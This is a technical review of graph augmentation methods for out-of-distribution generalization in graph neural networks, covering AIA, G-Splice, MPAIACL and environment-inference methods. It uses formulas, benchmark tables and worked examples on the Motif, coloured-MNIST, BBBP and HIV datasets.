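Suppose one alteration gives a loss of 1.0 at a squared distance of 1, and another gives a loss of 1.2 at a squared distance of 3. With $\gamma = 0.5$, they score 0.5 and −0.3, so the search picks the milder alteration. With $\gamma = 0.05$, they score 0.95 and 1.05, so the search picks the stronger one.

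The classifier receives only the representation, so changing something the encoder ignores neither raises the loss nor incurs a penalty. The search is therefore limited to features the model already uses. For example, if the model relies on the nitro group and ignores scaffolds, the search will tend to alter the nitro group instead of trying new scaffolds.

They also prove that a larger radius produces at least as much covariate shift. The proof assumes that the new distributions are shifted copies of a rotationally symmetric one, which is hard to relate to graphs. The result can also hold trivially, because their measure counts only places where one distribution has zero probability, so it stays at 0 however far a normal distribution moves.

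### Two masks and one rule

Two networks with the same design each give every node and edge a number between 0 and 1. The adversarial mask $M_{\text{adv}}$ is low for the parts to weaken, and the stable mask $M_{\text{sta}}$ is high for the parts to protect. AIA combines them entry by entry,

$$\tilde{M} = (1-M_{\text{sta}})\odot M_{\text{adv}} + M_{\text{sta}},$$

and multiplies the graph's edges and node features by the result. Take an edge with an adversarial mask of 0.2. If its stable mask is 0.9, it keeps a weight of $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92$. If its stable mask is 0.1, it keeps only $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$. The weight lost is always $(1-M_{\text{sta}})(1-M_{\text{adv}})$, so an edge loses much of its weight only when both masks are low.

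For each batch, training makes two updates:

1. It adjusts the adversarial network to raise the loss, minus the distance penalty, on the graph with only the adversarial mask applied. Another penalty stops this network from removing too much.
2. It adjusts the classifier and the stable-mask network to lower the loss on two graphs, namely the part that the stable mask selects and the graph with the combined mask.

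The first update doesn't use the stable mask, so the adversarial network is rewarded for deleting the nitro group as much as it would be if nothing protected that group. If the network deleted only the nitro group, an accurate stable mask would restore it, and the combined graph would be almost the same as the original rather than a new environment.

The designer also has to choose what share of each graph the stable mask should cover, because otherwise the mask could mark everything as stable. The printed penalty lacks the absolute values that this needs, so it would push both masks towards zero whatever the chosen share. The share was 0.5 for Motif, the synthetic dataset in which a small motif determines the label. But a house motif has 5 nodes, and an average training graph has 17. Even if the mask gave all five house nodes a value of 1, the other 12 would have to average 0.29 to reach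 that share, so the mask has to protect some of the environment too.

The best share differs between datasets. Values between 0.3 and 0.8 worked well on Motif and on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. On the HIV molecules, the value had to be between 0.1 and 0.3. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the share needs careful tuning.

### When the stable mask is wrong

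Suppose the adversarial mask is 0.2 everywhere on a toxic molecule, and the stable mask protects either the right part or the wrong one:

| Part of the molecule | Weight kept, correct stable mask | Weight kept, reversed stable mask |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Scaffold | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The reversed mask removes most of the evidence for toxicity but leaves the label as "toxic". For example, a hypothetical classifier whose log-odds for toxicity are $4w-2$, where $w$ is the weight of the nitro group, gives the original molecule an 88% probability of being toxic. This falls to 84% with the correct mask and 29% with the reversed one. Training then lowers the loss by making the classifier either use the scaffold or call molecules toxic on weaker evidence. AIA also applies the stable mask when it makes predictions on new graphs, so a wrong mask harms those predictions too.

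Training may not correct such a mistake. If every toxic training molecule has both a nitro group and a certain ring, and no harmless one has either, a mask that protects only the ring does well on both parts of its loss, because the ring alone predicts the label and remains in the combined graph. In *Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-based Out-of-Distribution Augmentation*, Wang, Chang and Lin (2024) criticise AIA for relying on accurately separating stable features from environment features, and cite theoretical work suggesting that this can be impossible.

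Another method, LiSA, addresses the same risk. Its designers observed that changing a graph's structure can change its true label, so they train a generator to produce only subgraphs that keep the label (*A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, 2024). This hasn't solved the problem either. In tests reported in *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2024), LiSA scored 52.3% on Motif graphs with a new base, compared with 68.7% for ERM.

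The Motif dataset records where the true motif is in each graph, so AIA's stable mask can be checked directly. Sui and colleagues measured how much the augmented versions of a graph varied, using an entropy scaled from 0 to 1. Under AIA, the environment features scored 0.508 and the stable features 0.259, compared with 0.933 and 0.971 under random edge removal. The stable mask gives some protection, but the stable features still vary about half as much as the environment features, when ideally they wouldn't vary at all. The entropy measures only variation, so it doesn't measure how many motifs became unrecognisable.

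### Accuracy in new environments

The next table shows the results for ERM and AIA alongside two simpler augmentations from the comparison by Wang and colleagues, which randomly drop nodes or mask node features, respectively. The figures are accuracies for Motif and the digits, and areas under the ROC curve for the molecules, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| New environment | ERM | AIA | Random node dropping | Random feature masking |
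|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 68.66 ± 4.25 | 73.64 ± 5.15 | 74.55 ± 5.56 | 64.98 ± 6.95 |
| Motif, size | 51.74 ± 2.88 | 55.85 ± 7.98 | 54.14 ± 3.11 | 52.24 ± 3.75 |
| Coloured MNIST graphs | 28.60 ± 1.87 | 36.37 ± 4.44 | 33.01 ± 0.12 | 44.85 ± 2.42 |
| BBBP molecules, scaffold | 68.10 ± 1.68 | 70.79 ± 1.53 | – | – |
| BBBP molecules, size | 78.29 ± 3.76 | 81.03 ± 5.15 | – | – |
| HIV molecules, scaffold | 69.58 ± 2.51 | 71.15 ± 1.81 | 71.18 ± 1.16 | 65.90 ± 3.68 |
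| HIV molecules, size | 59.94 ± 2.37 | 61.64 ± 3.37 | 58.52 ± 0.49 | 62.30 ± 3.17 |

AIA beats ERM on every row, as well as 15 other methods in the original comparison. Assuming ten runs per figure, the gain over ERM is more than twice its standard error on three rows: Motif base, the coloured digits and BBBP scaffold. The other four gains could be due to chance. Even the largest gain recovers little of the accuracy lost to the shift, since ERM scored 78.0% on digits in familiar colours.

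The original comparison did not include the two random augmentations. Node dropping does slightly better than AIA on Motif base and nearly the same on HIV scaffolds, and feature masking does much better than AIA on the coloured digits. But neither is reliable, and AIA beats each of them on three of the five rows they share. AIA's advantage is therefore that it never falls below ERM here, although another method may do better on a given shift.

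Removing either of AIA's two networks lowered accuracy. Sui and colleagues also kept the stable mask but replaced the adversarial mask with a random one that set 20% of its entries to zero. This version beat ERM but did worse than AIA, so part of AIA's gain over ERM comes from protecting stable features while changing the rest at random.

AIA also helped under correlation shift. It scored 49.7% on the coloured digits, compared with 42.9% for ERM, and 68.1 on HIV molecules split by size, compared with 63.3 for ERM. The HIV score is the highest in the paper's table. DIR, run with its published default settings, came second with 66.8.

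Training takes 1.4 to 2.1 times as long as with ERM. Sui and colleagues warn that updating the networks in alternation may make training unstable, which could explain the large spread on Motif size. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Zeng and Gan, 2025) extends AIA with a contrastive loss that pushes the representations of stable and environment features apart.

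### How close do the augmented graphs come to the test graphs?

Sui and colleagues also estimated the covariate-shift distance between the test graphs and the training graphs, before and after augmentation:

| Split | Original training graphs | After random edge removal | After AIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 0.557 | 0.515 | 0.462 |
| Motif, size | 0.522 | 0.161 | 0.098 |
| Coloured MNIST graphs | 0.490 | 0.539 | 0.307 |
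| BBBP molecules, scaffold | 0.419 | 0.737 | 0.393 |

Random edge removal moves the molecules much further from the test data, while AIA moves them slightly closer, from 0.419 to 0.393. That change is well within the original estimate's spread of 0.079, so AIA seems to have avoided pushing the molecules away from the test data rather than brought them closer to the new scaffolds.

The distance estimates for Motif size, 0.522 before augmentation and 0.098 after, are more surprising. According to Wang and colleagues, the training graphs in this split have 6 to 45 nodes and the test graphs have 68 to 155. No graph could belong to both sets, so the distance is 1 by definition. A mask can't add nodes, so the distance is still 1 after augmentation.

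This can happen because, as the appendix explains, Sui and colleagues compare learned features rather than the graphs themselves. They train a classifier to tell two sets of graphs apart, fit a smooth density to the features it learns for each set, and integrate the difference between the densities over the places where one falls below a threshold. The result describes how much the features overlap. A small graph and a large one can have similar features, for example if the encoder averages over nodes. The original estimate for this split also has a spread of 0.421, nearly as large as the estimate itself.

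The accuracies also suggest that the augmented graphs are not really close to the large test graphs. AIA reached 55.9% on them, while ERM reached 92.3% on graphs of familiar sizes. Random edge removal brought the estimated distance down to 0.161, but its accuracy was only 45.6%, below ERM's.

### What a mask can and cannot make

A mask can only remove or weaken what is already in a graph, but this is enough to create some new environments, such as the path bases of Motif's test graphs. Deleting the rungs of a training ladder leaves two paths, and deleting a wheel's spokes and one edge of its rim leaves one path. Masking can also imitate a shift towards smaller molecules, as in the HIV size split.

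New colours are harder to create because each node's mask is a single number that multiplies all its features. The mask can fade a colour but can't turn red into green. Masking can also produce only smaller structures, not larger graphs, so it covers only one direction of a size shift, as Li and colleagues point out in their criticism of AIA (which they call by an earlier name, AdvCA). Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that altering existing graphs may leave some overlap with the training distribution, and they suggest generating new graphs instead.

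### Joining graphs to make larger ones

Li and colleagues propose G-Splice, which builds new graphs from pieces of several training graphs. Unlike AIA, it requires an environment label for each graph, which lets it find the pieces by comparing pairs of graphs. A house on a wheel and a house on a ladder have the same class label but different environments, so the part they share should be the stable feature. A house on a wheel and a cycle on a wheel share the environment feature.

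A generative network then adds edges, called bridges, to join the pieces. It adds no new nodes. The method can produce

- a stable part on its own,
- a stable part joined to several environment parts, or
- several whole graphs joined together.

The augmentation joined two to four graphs or environment parts at a time. Joining four 45-node graphs produces a 180-node graph, which is larger than any test graph in Motif's size split.

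A joined graph can contain stable parts from different classes, so its label is the average of the original graphs' labels. A house graph joined to a cycle graph is labeled half house and half cycle. Averaging makes sense for Motif but not for every task. If a nitro group alone makes a molecule toxic, joining a toxic molecule to a harmless one gives a toxic molecule, but averaging would label it half toxic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not cover all cases.

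On the large Motif graphs, G-Splice scored 86.5%, compared with 51.7% for ERM and 55.9% for AIA. However, G-Splice had two advantages over AIA. It had environment labels showing that size was the feature that varied, and its settings were chosen on a validation set of graphs with 20 to 75 nodes, many of them larger than any in training.

The next table shows what each kind of new graph contributes. All of these versions also penalize differences in loss between environments.

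| Added graphs | Motif, larger test graphs | HIV, smaller test molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Stable parts alone | 76.95 | 63.04 |
| Stable parts with environment parts | 72.10 | 62.65 |
| Whole graphs joined together | 85.07 | 63.94 |

Joining whole graphs works best on Motif, as expected from the argument about size. But stable parts alone, which are smaller than the training graphs, already raise accuracy by about 25 points over ERM, so most of the gain doesn't require larger graphs. It seems to come from isolating the motif correctly, which a mask could also do if it found the right nodes. On the HIV molecules, joining whole graphs did at least as well as using stable parts alone, although the test molecules are smaller than those in training. The differences there are within the spread, so extrapolating in the right direction had no clear effect.

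The bridges matter for molecules. On the HIV size split, joining the pieces without bridges scored 60.4, compared with 62.4 for random bridges and 64.5 for generated ones.

For node features such as colour, Li and colleagues use a simpler form of extrapolation. Given feature values $x_i$ and $x_j$ from two examples, they form

$$x_i + a(x_j - x_i), \qquad a > 1 \text{ or } a < 0,$$

which lies beyond the two values instead of between them. With values of 0.4 and 0.6 and $a = 1.5$, the result is 0.7. The method applies this only to features that appear to vary with the environment, and it keeps the label. On digits in a new colour, accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 31.7% when the new values lay between existing ones. Accuracy on familiar colours fell from 78.0% to 69.5%.

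### Generating graphs without a mask

Wang and colleagues avoid both the stable mask and the environment labels. They train a diffusion model on the training graphs, then guide it with a classifier so that each generated graph fits a chosen label. A setting $\lambda$ controls how far the generated graphs stray from the training data. The model samples a graph $G$ with label $y$ in proportion to

$$p(G,y)^{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

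At $\lambda = 0$, this is the training distribution. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the exponent is 0.9, so a graph that was 100 times rarer than another becomes only 63 times rarer.

Their method reached 54.6% on the coloured digits and 66.5 on the HIV size split, both well above AIA. On the large Motif graphs it reached only 60.8%. In that split, each step of 0.01 in $\lambda$ adds about one node, and the largest value they tried was 0.05, so the generated graphs were still much smaller than the test graphs.

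Wang and colleagues checked whether the new graphs kept their stable features by using the same classifier that had guided the generation. It gave the intended label an average probability above 0.95. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that relied on an environment feature would also give high probabilities to graphs containing that feature.

Their ablation separates the effect of new environments from that of keeping the label correct. On Motif graphs with a new base, guidance towards the label alone raised accuracy from ERM's 68.7% to 74.6%. Adding exploration raised it only to 75.3%, a difference well within the spread. Exploration alone gave 66.3%, below ERM.

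## What does a contrastive loss add to adversarial augmentation?

Adding contrastive losses to AIA, Sui and colleagues' adversarial method, raises accuracy under some graph shifts, most clearly from small to large Motif graphs. But no published test shows that the extended method, MPAIACL, finds stable features better than AIA does. Zeng and Gan developed MPAIACL after plotting AIA's representations of BBBP molecules split by size. The representations of the stable and environment parts overlapped, and the researchers argue that pushing them apart should help the model distinguish the two parts.

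### The two added losses

MPAIACL keeps AIA's two masks, so it has four representations of each graph:

- $h_o$, for the original graph,
- $h_s$, for the part that the stable mask selects,
- $h_e$, for the graph under the adversarial mask, which stands for the environment, and
- $h_a$, for the augmented graph, in which the adversary weakens only what the stable mask leaves unprotected.

The first added loss is a form of InfoNCE. Over $N$ graphs it is

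$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s(h_s^i,\,h_a^i)/\tau}}{e^{s(h_s^i,\,h_a^i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(h_s^i,\,h_e^j)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is similarity and $\tau$ the temperature. It pulls each graph's stable part towards its augmented version and pushes it away from the environment representations. (The printed formula has $h_e^i$ in place of $h_e^j$, which would count the graph's own environment $N$ times.) The classifier and the stable-mask network minimise this loss, with weight $\lambda$, plus AIA's label loss, which is the classification error on the stable part and on the augmented graph. Zeng and Gan keep it as an anchor, because the contrastive loss alone would let the representations move without any link to the task.

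The second addition is a triplet loss, which changes the adversary's incentive:

$$\max\left(0,\; d(h_o,h_o') - d(h_o,h_e) + m\right).$$

Here $d$ is Euclidean distance, $m$ is a margin, and $h_o'$ is a copy of $h_o$ with some entries randomly set to zero. If the copy is 0.2 from the original and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.4 when the environment representation is 0.3 from the original, and zero once it is at least 0.7 away. The adversary maximises the classification error on its own masked graph while keeping the triplet loss low, so it benefits from moving the environment representation away from the original until that loss reaches zero. AIA penalises the adversary for the same movement.

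Each training round updates the stable-mask network, then the adversary. The extra losses increase AIA's running time by up to 14% on Motif and the molecules, and by 38% on the coloured digits.

### What the contrastive loss favours on its own

In SimCLR, the negatives are views of other images, so the loss keeps different images apart. In MPAIACL, the negatives are all environment representations, so nothing in the contrastive loss separates the stable parts of two graphs, even if one molecule is toxic and the other harmless.

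If $s$ is cosine similarity, as in SimCLR, the loss is lowest when the stable parts of all graphs point in one direction and the environments all point in the opposite direction. The table gives the loss for a batch of four graphs, two from each class, at a temperature of 0.5. In every row, each stable part matches its augmented version perfectly.

| Stable parts of the two classes | Environment representations | Contrastive loss |
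|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Opposite direction | 0.07 |
| At right angles | Opposite the midpoint of the two classes | 0.12 |
| Opposite directions | At right angles to both classes | 0.43 |

The contrastive loss therefore favours merging the classes, and only the label loss opposes this. A large $\lambda$ should then reduce accuracy, and the one published sensitivity test is consistent with that. On BBBP molecules split by size, accuracy tended to fall as Zeng and Gan raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, with a sharp drop at 0.6. Accuracy barely changed on the scaffold split. Their default is $\lambda = 1$, so a smaller weight might have given better results on the size split.

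### Separation does not identify the stable part

The paper's theoretical section states that after contrastive training

$$\|h_s' - h_e\| \gg \|h_s - h_e\|,$$

where $h_s'$ is the new stable representation, and it makes a similar statement about the environment representation. It derives neither. With cosine similarity the first doesn't follow, because cosine ignores length. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. If training turned them to point in opposite directions but shrank them to length 0.5, they would be only 1.0 apart. Zeng and Gan did measure a larger relative distance under MPAIACL than under AIA on BBBP, so the separation is real there, whatever its cause.

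Even a wide separation doesn't show which representation holds the stable features. The adversary weakens whatever the classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on a ring that happens to be common in toxic molecules, the adversary weakens the ring, and what remains includes the nitro group that makes the molecules toxic. The contrastive loss then pushes the ring's representation away from the nitro group's. The loss can be just as low as with the correct assignment, because it depends only on similarities.

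The label loss doesn't always correct this mistake. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) analyse graphs made of a stable piece and a spurious piece. In one example, the stable piece agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The spurious piece agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, or 85% overall. The lowest possible label loss is 0.56 with the stable piece alone and 0.42 with the spurious piece alone, so a mask that selects the spurious piece can reach a lower loss. They prove that if a method mistakes each piece for the other and then recombines pieces from different graphs, the stable piece agrees with the label only half the time in the new data, while the spurious piece still agrees 85% of the time. They add that adversarial augmentation would also destroy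 the stable piece.

The positive pairs don't help either. A graph's stable part and its augmented version share everything the stable mask protects, even if some of it isn't stable. The mask can raise their similarity by protecting more, and if it protected the whole graph, the two would be identical. AIA has a penalty that controls how much of each graph the stable mask covers, but the printed objective for MPAIACL's stable mask has no such penalty. In the example molecules that Zeng and Gan drew, MPAIACL tended to mark more of the structure as stable than AIA did. They say that whether MPAIACL captures stable features more consistently still needs investigation.

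Pairs drawn from different graphs carry more information. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIGA, which selects a part of each graph and pulls together the parts selected from graphs with the same label. Two toxic molecules with different scaffolds share the nitro group, so selecting that group gives a closer match than selecting the scaffolds. CIGA's guarantee still assumes that, within a class, the stable features vary no more than the spurious ones. The two-piece example violates this assumption.

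### Accuracy compared with AIA

The next table covers the seven covariate shifts that both papers tested. It lists AIA twice, once with the scores Sui and colleagues published and once with those Zeng and Gan list for it. The last column shows GALA, which uses an assistant model to detect where spurious patterns stop holding. Scores are accuracies for Motif and the digits, and areas under the ROC curve for the molecules.

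| Split | ERM | AIA, as first published | AIA, as listed later | MPAIACL | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 68.66 | 73.64 | 68.93 | 69.77 | 55.03 |
| Motif, size | 51.74 | 55.85 | 55.85 | 63.71 | 54.78 |
| Coloured MNIST graphs | 28.60 | 36.37 | 36.37 | 42.35 | 53.30 |
| BBBP molecules, scaffold | 68.10 | 70.79 | 68.03 | 69.64 | 57.80 |
| BBBP molecules, size | 78.29 | 81.03 | 81.03 | 82.76 | 68.94 |
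| HIV molecules, scaffold | 69.58 | 71.15 | 71.15 | 69.69 | 67.37 |
| HIV molecules, size | 59.94 | 61.64 | 56.30 | 60.39 | 58.76 |

MPAIACL beats ERM on every row, though by only 0.1 points on HIV scaffolds. It beats the later AIA scores on six rows but the original ones on only three. Four of the later scores match the originals exactly, including their standard deviations, and the other three are lower. Of those three, the Motif base score looks too low, because *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists AIA at 72.91 there, close to the original 73.64.

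MPAIACL beats AIA's original scores by 7.9 points on Motif size and 6.0 on the coloured digits, but its average on the four molecular splits is half a point lower than AIA's. The Motif size result is the best sign that MPAIACL may be isolating stable features better. A mask can't make graphs larger, so the gain can't come from imitating the large test graphs. If both methods had ten runs, this gain would be about 2.6 times its standard error.

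GALA scores 11 points higher than MPAIACL on the coloured digits. But it scores below ERM on seven of the nine splits for which Zeng and Gan report GALA results, including two splits of BACE, another molecular dataset.

The evaluation also covers six molecular datasets, including BBBP, each with a size split and a scaffold split. MPAIACL has the highest score on 7 of the 12 splits, five of which are size splits. Its average gain over ERM is 2.9 points on size splits and 1.4 on scaffold splits. On four of the seven splits where it scores highest, it leads the next-best method by less than 0.4 points.

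Some reported standard deviations are surprisingly small. On BBBP size, the standard deviation is 0.03 for MPAIACL and 5.15 for AIA. With 203 molecules in the test set, swapping the ranking of one positive and one negative molecule changes the score by at least 0.01 points, so the runs must have ranked the molecules almost identically. Either the method is very insensitive to its random starting point, or the runs shared much of their randomness.

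Under correlation shift, MPAIACL leads on both Motif splits and CIGA leads on both HIV splits. MPAIACL scores 69.4% on Motif size, against 65.6% for ERM, and 81.6% on Motif base, against 81.4% for ERM. AIA's original score on Motif base is higher than MPAIACL's, at 82.5%.

### The missing row in the ablation

Zeng and Gan removed each added loss in turn. Removing the contrastive loss does not turn MPAIACL back into AIA, because the adversary still has the triplet loss. The table shows the results on BBBP.

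| Version | Contrastive loss | Adversary's distance from the original graph | Score relative to AIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | No | Penalised | 0 |
| MPAIACL without the contrastive loss | No | Rewarded up to a margin | −3.68 |
| MPAIACL without the distance term | Yes | No effect | +1.78 |
| Full MPAIACL | Yes | Rewarded up to a margin | +4.01 |
| AIA plus the contrastive loss | Yes | Penalised | Not tested |

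The triplet loss hurts on its own but helps when combined with the contrastive loss. This may be because a stronger adversary distorts the graphs too much to learn from unless another loss ties them to the protected part. The table can't confirm this, and without the last row it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a contrastive loss to AIA.

The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. The full method's lead of 4.01 doesn't match the main results, where it leads the later AIA scores by 1.7 points on BBBP size and 1.6 on BBBP scaffold. Zeng and Gan acknowledge that the augmented environments may not be realistic, and that contrastive learning can make this worse.

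### Random masking at chance level

GraphCL, an earlier contrastive method without a stable mask, does far worse than ERM in the same tests:

| Split | ERM | GraphCL | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 68.66 | 33.11 | 33.3 |
| Motif, size | 51.74 | 33.21 | 33.3 |
| Coloured MNIST graphs | 28.60 | 10.39 | 10 |
| HIV molecules, scaffold | 69.58 | 50.71 | 50 |
| HIV molecules, size | 59.94 | 48.87 | 50 |
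| BACE molecules, size | 82.22 | 69.29 | 50 |

Zeng and Gan say such failures occur because random augmentation destroys stable features, but other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Sui and colleagues found that random edge removal with ordinary label training scored 45.08% on Motif base and 22.65% on the coloured digits, below ERM but well above chance. *Molecular Contrastive Learning of Representations via Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that masking a random 25% subgraph during supervised training improved results on all seven molecular benchmarks tested, by 7.2% on average.

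Zeng and Gan's version of GraphCL, which used only attribute masking, also differs from the one its designers recommend. In *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations*, You, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried four augmentations: dropping nodes, adding or removing edges, masking node attributes, and sampling a connected subgraph. For molecules they chose node dropping and subgraphs. They found that changing edges hurt performance on one molecular dataset, where each edge is a chemical bond.

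In experiments by You and colleagues, a network pre-trained with GraphCL and then fine-tuned with labels scored 76.0 on ClinTox, a toxicity dataset, compared with 58.0 without pre-training. On Tox21, another toxicity dataset, pre-training made almost no difference (73.9 against 74.0). The corresponding GraphCL scores in the MPAIACL paper are between 43 and 49. The training procedures and splits differ, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, but the ClinTox gain shows that GraphCL can learn useful features from molecules.

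A score at chance level could mean that GraphCL learned nothing about the task, or that it learned features that failed in the new environment. Testing it on held-out graphs from the training environments would show which is true. There may also be a problem with how the random methods were run, since random edge removal on HIV scaffolds scores 56.3 in the MPAIACL paper and 70.8 in the AIA paper.

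### Counting the edges of the true motif

Yao and colleagues have already tested the stable mask directly, using Motif's record of the true motif to compare AIA, CIGA, GSAT, and their own method, PrunE. They took each method's highest-ranked edges, 1.5 times as many as the motif contains, and counted how many belonged to the motif. PrunE retained the most motif edges.

PrunE has no contrastive loss. It learns a probability of keeping each edge and adds two penalties to the label loss. One keeps the share of retained edges close to a target, often between 50% and 85%, and the other pushes the probabilities of the least useful edges towards zero. The idea is that most spurious edges predict the label poorly and are easy to discard, whereas picking out exactly the stable edges is hard. The pruned graph still contains some spurious edges that predict the label well.

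PrunE scores higher than MPAIACL on five of the six covariate shifts that both papers report. On Motif base it reaches 91.5%, compared with 69.8% for MPAIACL. On Motif size the scores are 66.5% and 63.7%, a difference well within the spread. Gains of this size therefore do not require a contrastive loss.

The same count would show whether MPAIACL's gains come from finding stable features. It should be run on AIA, AIA plus the contrastive loss, and full MPAIACL, all tuned equally. If the contrastive loss helps identify the motif, more of the top-ranked edges should belong to the motif when the loss is added. The number of edges counted has to be the same for every method, because a mask that covers the whole graph also covers the whole motif.

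A harder version could use Spurious-Motif, a related dataset in which the experimenter sets how strongly the base graph predicts the label during training. If MPAIACL's mask shifted from the motif to the base as this correlation grew, but the stable and environment representations stayed far apart, that would show directly that the separation does not depend on having found the stable part.

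## Can environments be invented when the data carry no environment labels?

A program can invent environments for data without environment labels, but we can't tell from the data alone whether the invented environments resemble the real ones. Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that two different sets of environments can produce exactly the same pooled graphs. A method given only those graphs can't distinguish the two cases, so it fails in at least one. To do better, it needs an assumption about how stable features differ from spurious ones, or information from outside the graphs.

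### Swapping parts between graphs

One way to invent an environment is to attach the stable part of one graph to the rest of another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, did this with DIR. A network scores every edge, and the highest-scoring edges (40% of them, for instance) form the presumed stable part. The program stores what remains of every graph and pairs each presumed stable part with remainders from other graphs. All the graphs that receive the same remainder $s$ make up one invented environment, with average loss $R_s$. Training minimises

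$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s(R_s),$$

so it favours a loss that is low and about equal in all the invented environments.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, proposed a similar method, GREA, for small datasets, such as one with 595 training polymers. GREA gives each node a probability of belonging to the stable part, and uses these probabilities to split the graph's representation into a presumed stable part and an environment. The classifier then trains on the stable part alone and on that part combined with another graph's environment, with the label of the graph that supplied the stable part in both cases. GREA combines representations instead of graphs because it is hard to work out how pieces of different molecules should join.

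This works well if the network has found the nitro group. The new examples, all labeled "toxic", pair the nitro group with many scaffolds, so the scaffold no longer predicts the label. The method causes problems when the network has found the wrong part.

### A mistake that recombination makes worse

Chen and colleagues study this question with their two-piece graphs, each made of a stable piece and a spurious piece. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable piece points to the wrong label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, and the spurious piece does so with probability $\beta_e$ in environment $e$. The two errors are independent. Each environment is therefore defined by the pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$.

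The idea comes from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), which proves that two environments with different values of $\beta_e$ are enough to determine the invariant predictors. That proof assumes the learner knows which environment each example came from.

Suppose the stable piece is a chemical group and the spurious piece is a ring, each with one version that indicates "toxic" and one that indicates "harmless". In the first example, the environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). Pooling them in equal amounts gives (0.25, 0.15), so the group matches the label 75% of the time and the ring 85%. A network that selects the most predictive piece will therefore select the ring.

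Recombination then treats each molecule's ring as the stable part and attaches groups from all the other molecules to it. The label stays with the ring. Half of all molecules have the toxic version of the group, so a ring labelled "toxic" now gets that version only half the time. The table shows the effect on the toxic examples.

| Pieces that point to the right label | Original data (%) | After recombination (%) |
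|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75 | 42.5 |
| Ring only | 21.25 | 42.5 |
| Group only | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 3.75 | 7.5 |

The invented environment is (0.5, 0.15), so the group, which was the only reliable signal, now carries no information.

If the network had chosen the group, the same procedure would have produced (0.25, 0.5) and removed the ring's influence. Recombination reinforces the network's initial choice. The variance term in DIR doesn't detect the mistake either, because a classifier that uses only the ring has the same average loss whichever group the program attaches.

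Inventing more varied environments doesn't always help. *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (2024) describes a method that produced 25 clusters of environment parts on the BACE molecules, compared with 6 for GREA. The paper reports large benefits on Spurious-Motif, where the shift is large. On BACE and BBBP, where it describes the shift as small, it warns that more varied environments may widen the gap between training and test data and lower accuracy.

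### Two explanations for the same data

In the second example the environments are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), and pooling gives (0.2, 0.2). With environment labels, the stable piece is easy to identify, because the group is right 80% of the time in both environments, while the ring is right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the pooled data both are right 80% of the time. Swapping their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged, so the same data could have come from (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), where the ring is the stable piece. More data would make the estimates of the two 80% rates more precise but would not show which piece is stable.

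The pieces don't have to be equally predictive for this to happen. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, had already given an example with unequal ones, outside the graph setting:

| | Stable feature | How often it is wrong | How often the other feature is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | $X_1$ | 25% | 20% in one environment, 10% in the other |
| Second explanation | $X_2$ | 15% | 20% in one environment, 30% in the other |

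Under both explanations, $X_1$ is wrong 25% of the time in the pooled data, $X_2$ is wrong 15% of the time, and the errors are independent. The first two-piece example has the same pooled data, so even there the pooled data are not enough to identify the ring as the spurious piece.

They built two sets of coloured digits, one for each explanation. In the first, shape is stable and colour is spurious, as in the usual version of this dataset. In the second, colour is stable and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

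| Method | Uses environment labels | Accuracy, shape stable | Accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL uses a biased model trained by ERM to infer environments. On the usual digit benchmark, it matches IRM without needing environment labels. EIIL assumes that the feature ERM prefers is the spurious one, which is true in this benchmark. Its success doesn't carry over to data where the roles are reversed and ERM prefers the invariant feature.

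### Two assumptions that don't quite suffice

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable:

- **Variation sufficiency.** For every spurious part, at least two training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the stable part's relation stays the same.
- **Variation consistency.** The stable part is either more strongly related to the label than the spurious part in every training environment, or less strongly related in every one.

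The first is clearly necessary, because if the ring predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in every training environment, it would look stable even to someone with environment labels.

The second condition is meant to exclude the (0.2, 0.2) case. The wording above follows the paper's explanation and is stricter than the printed condition, which requires only that $H(C\mid Y) \neq H(S\mid Y)$. Here $H$ measures how uncertain the stable part $C$ or the spurious part $S$ remains once the label is known. In the second example, the stable part has an uncertainty of 0.72 bits, and the spurious part has 0.47 bits in one environment and 0.88 in the other. The two parts' uncertainties differ in each environment, so the printed condition admits the example it should rule out. The stricter version excludes it because the part with the higher uncertainty changes between environments.

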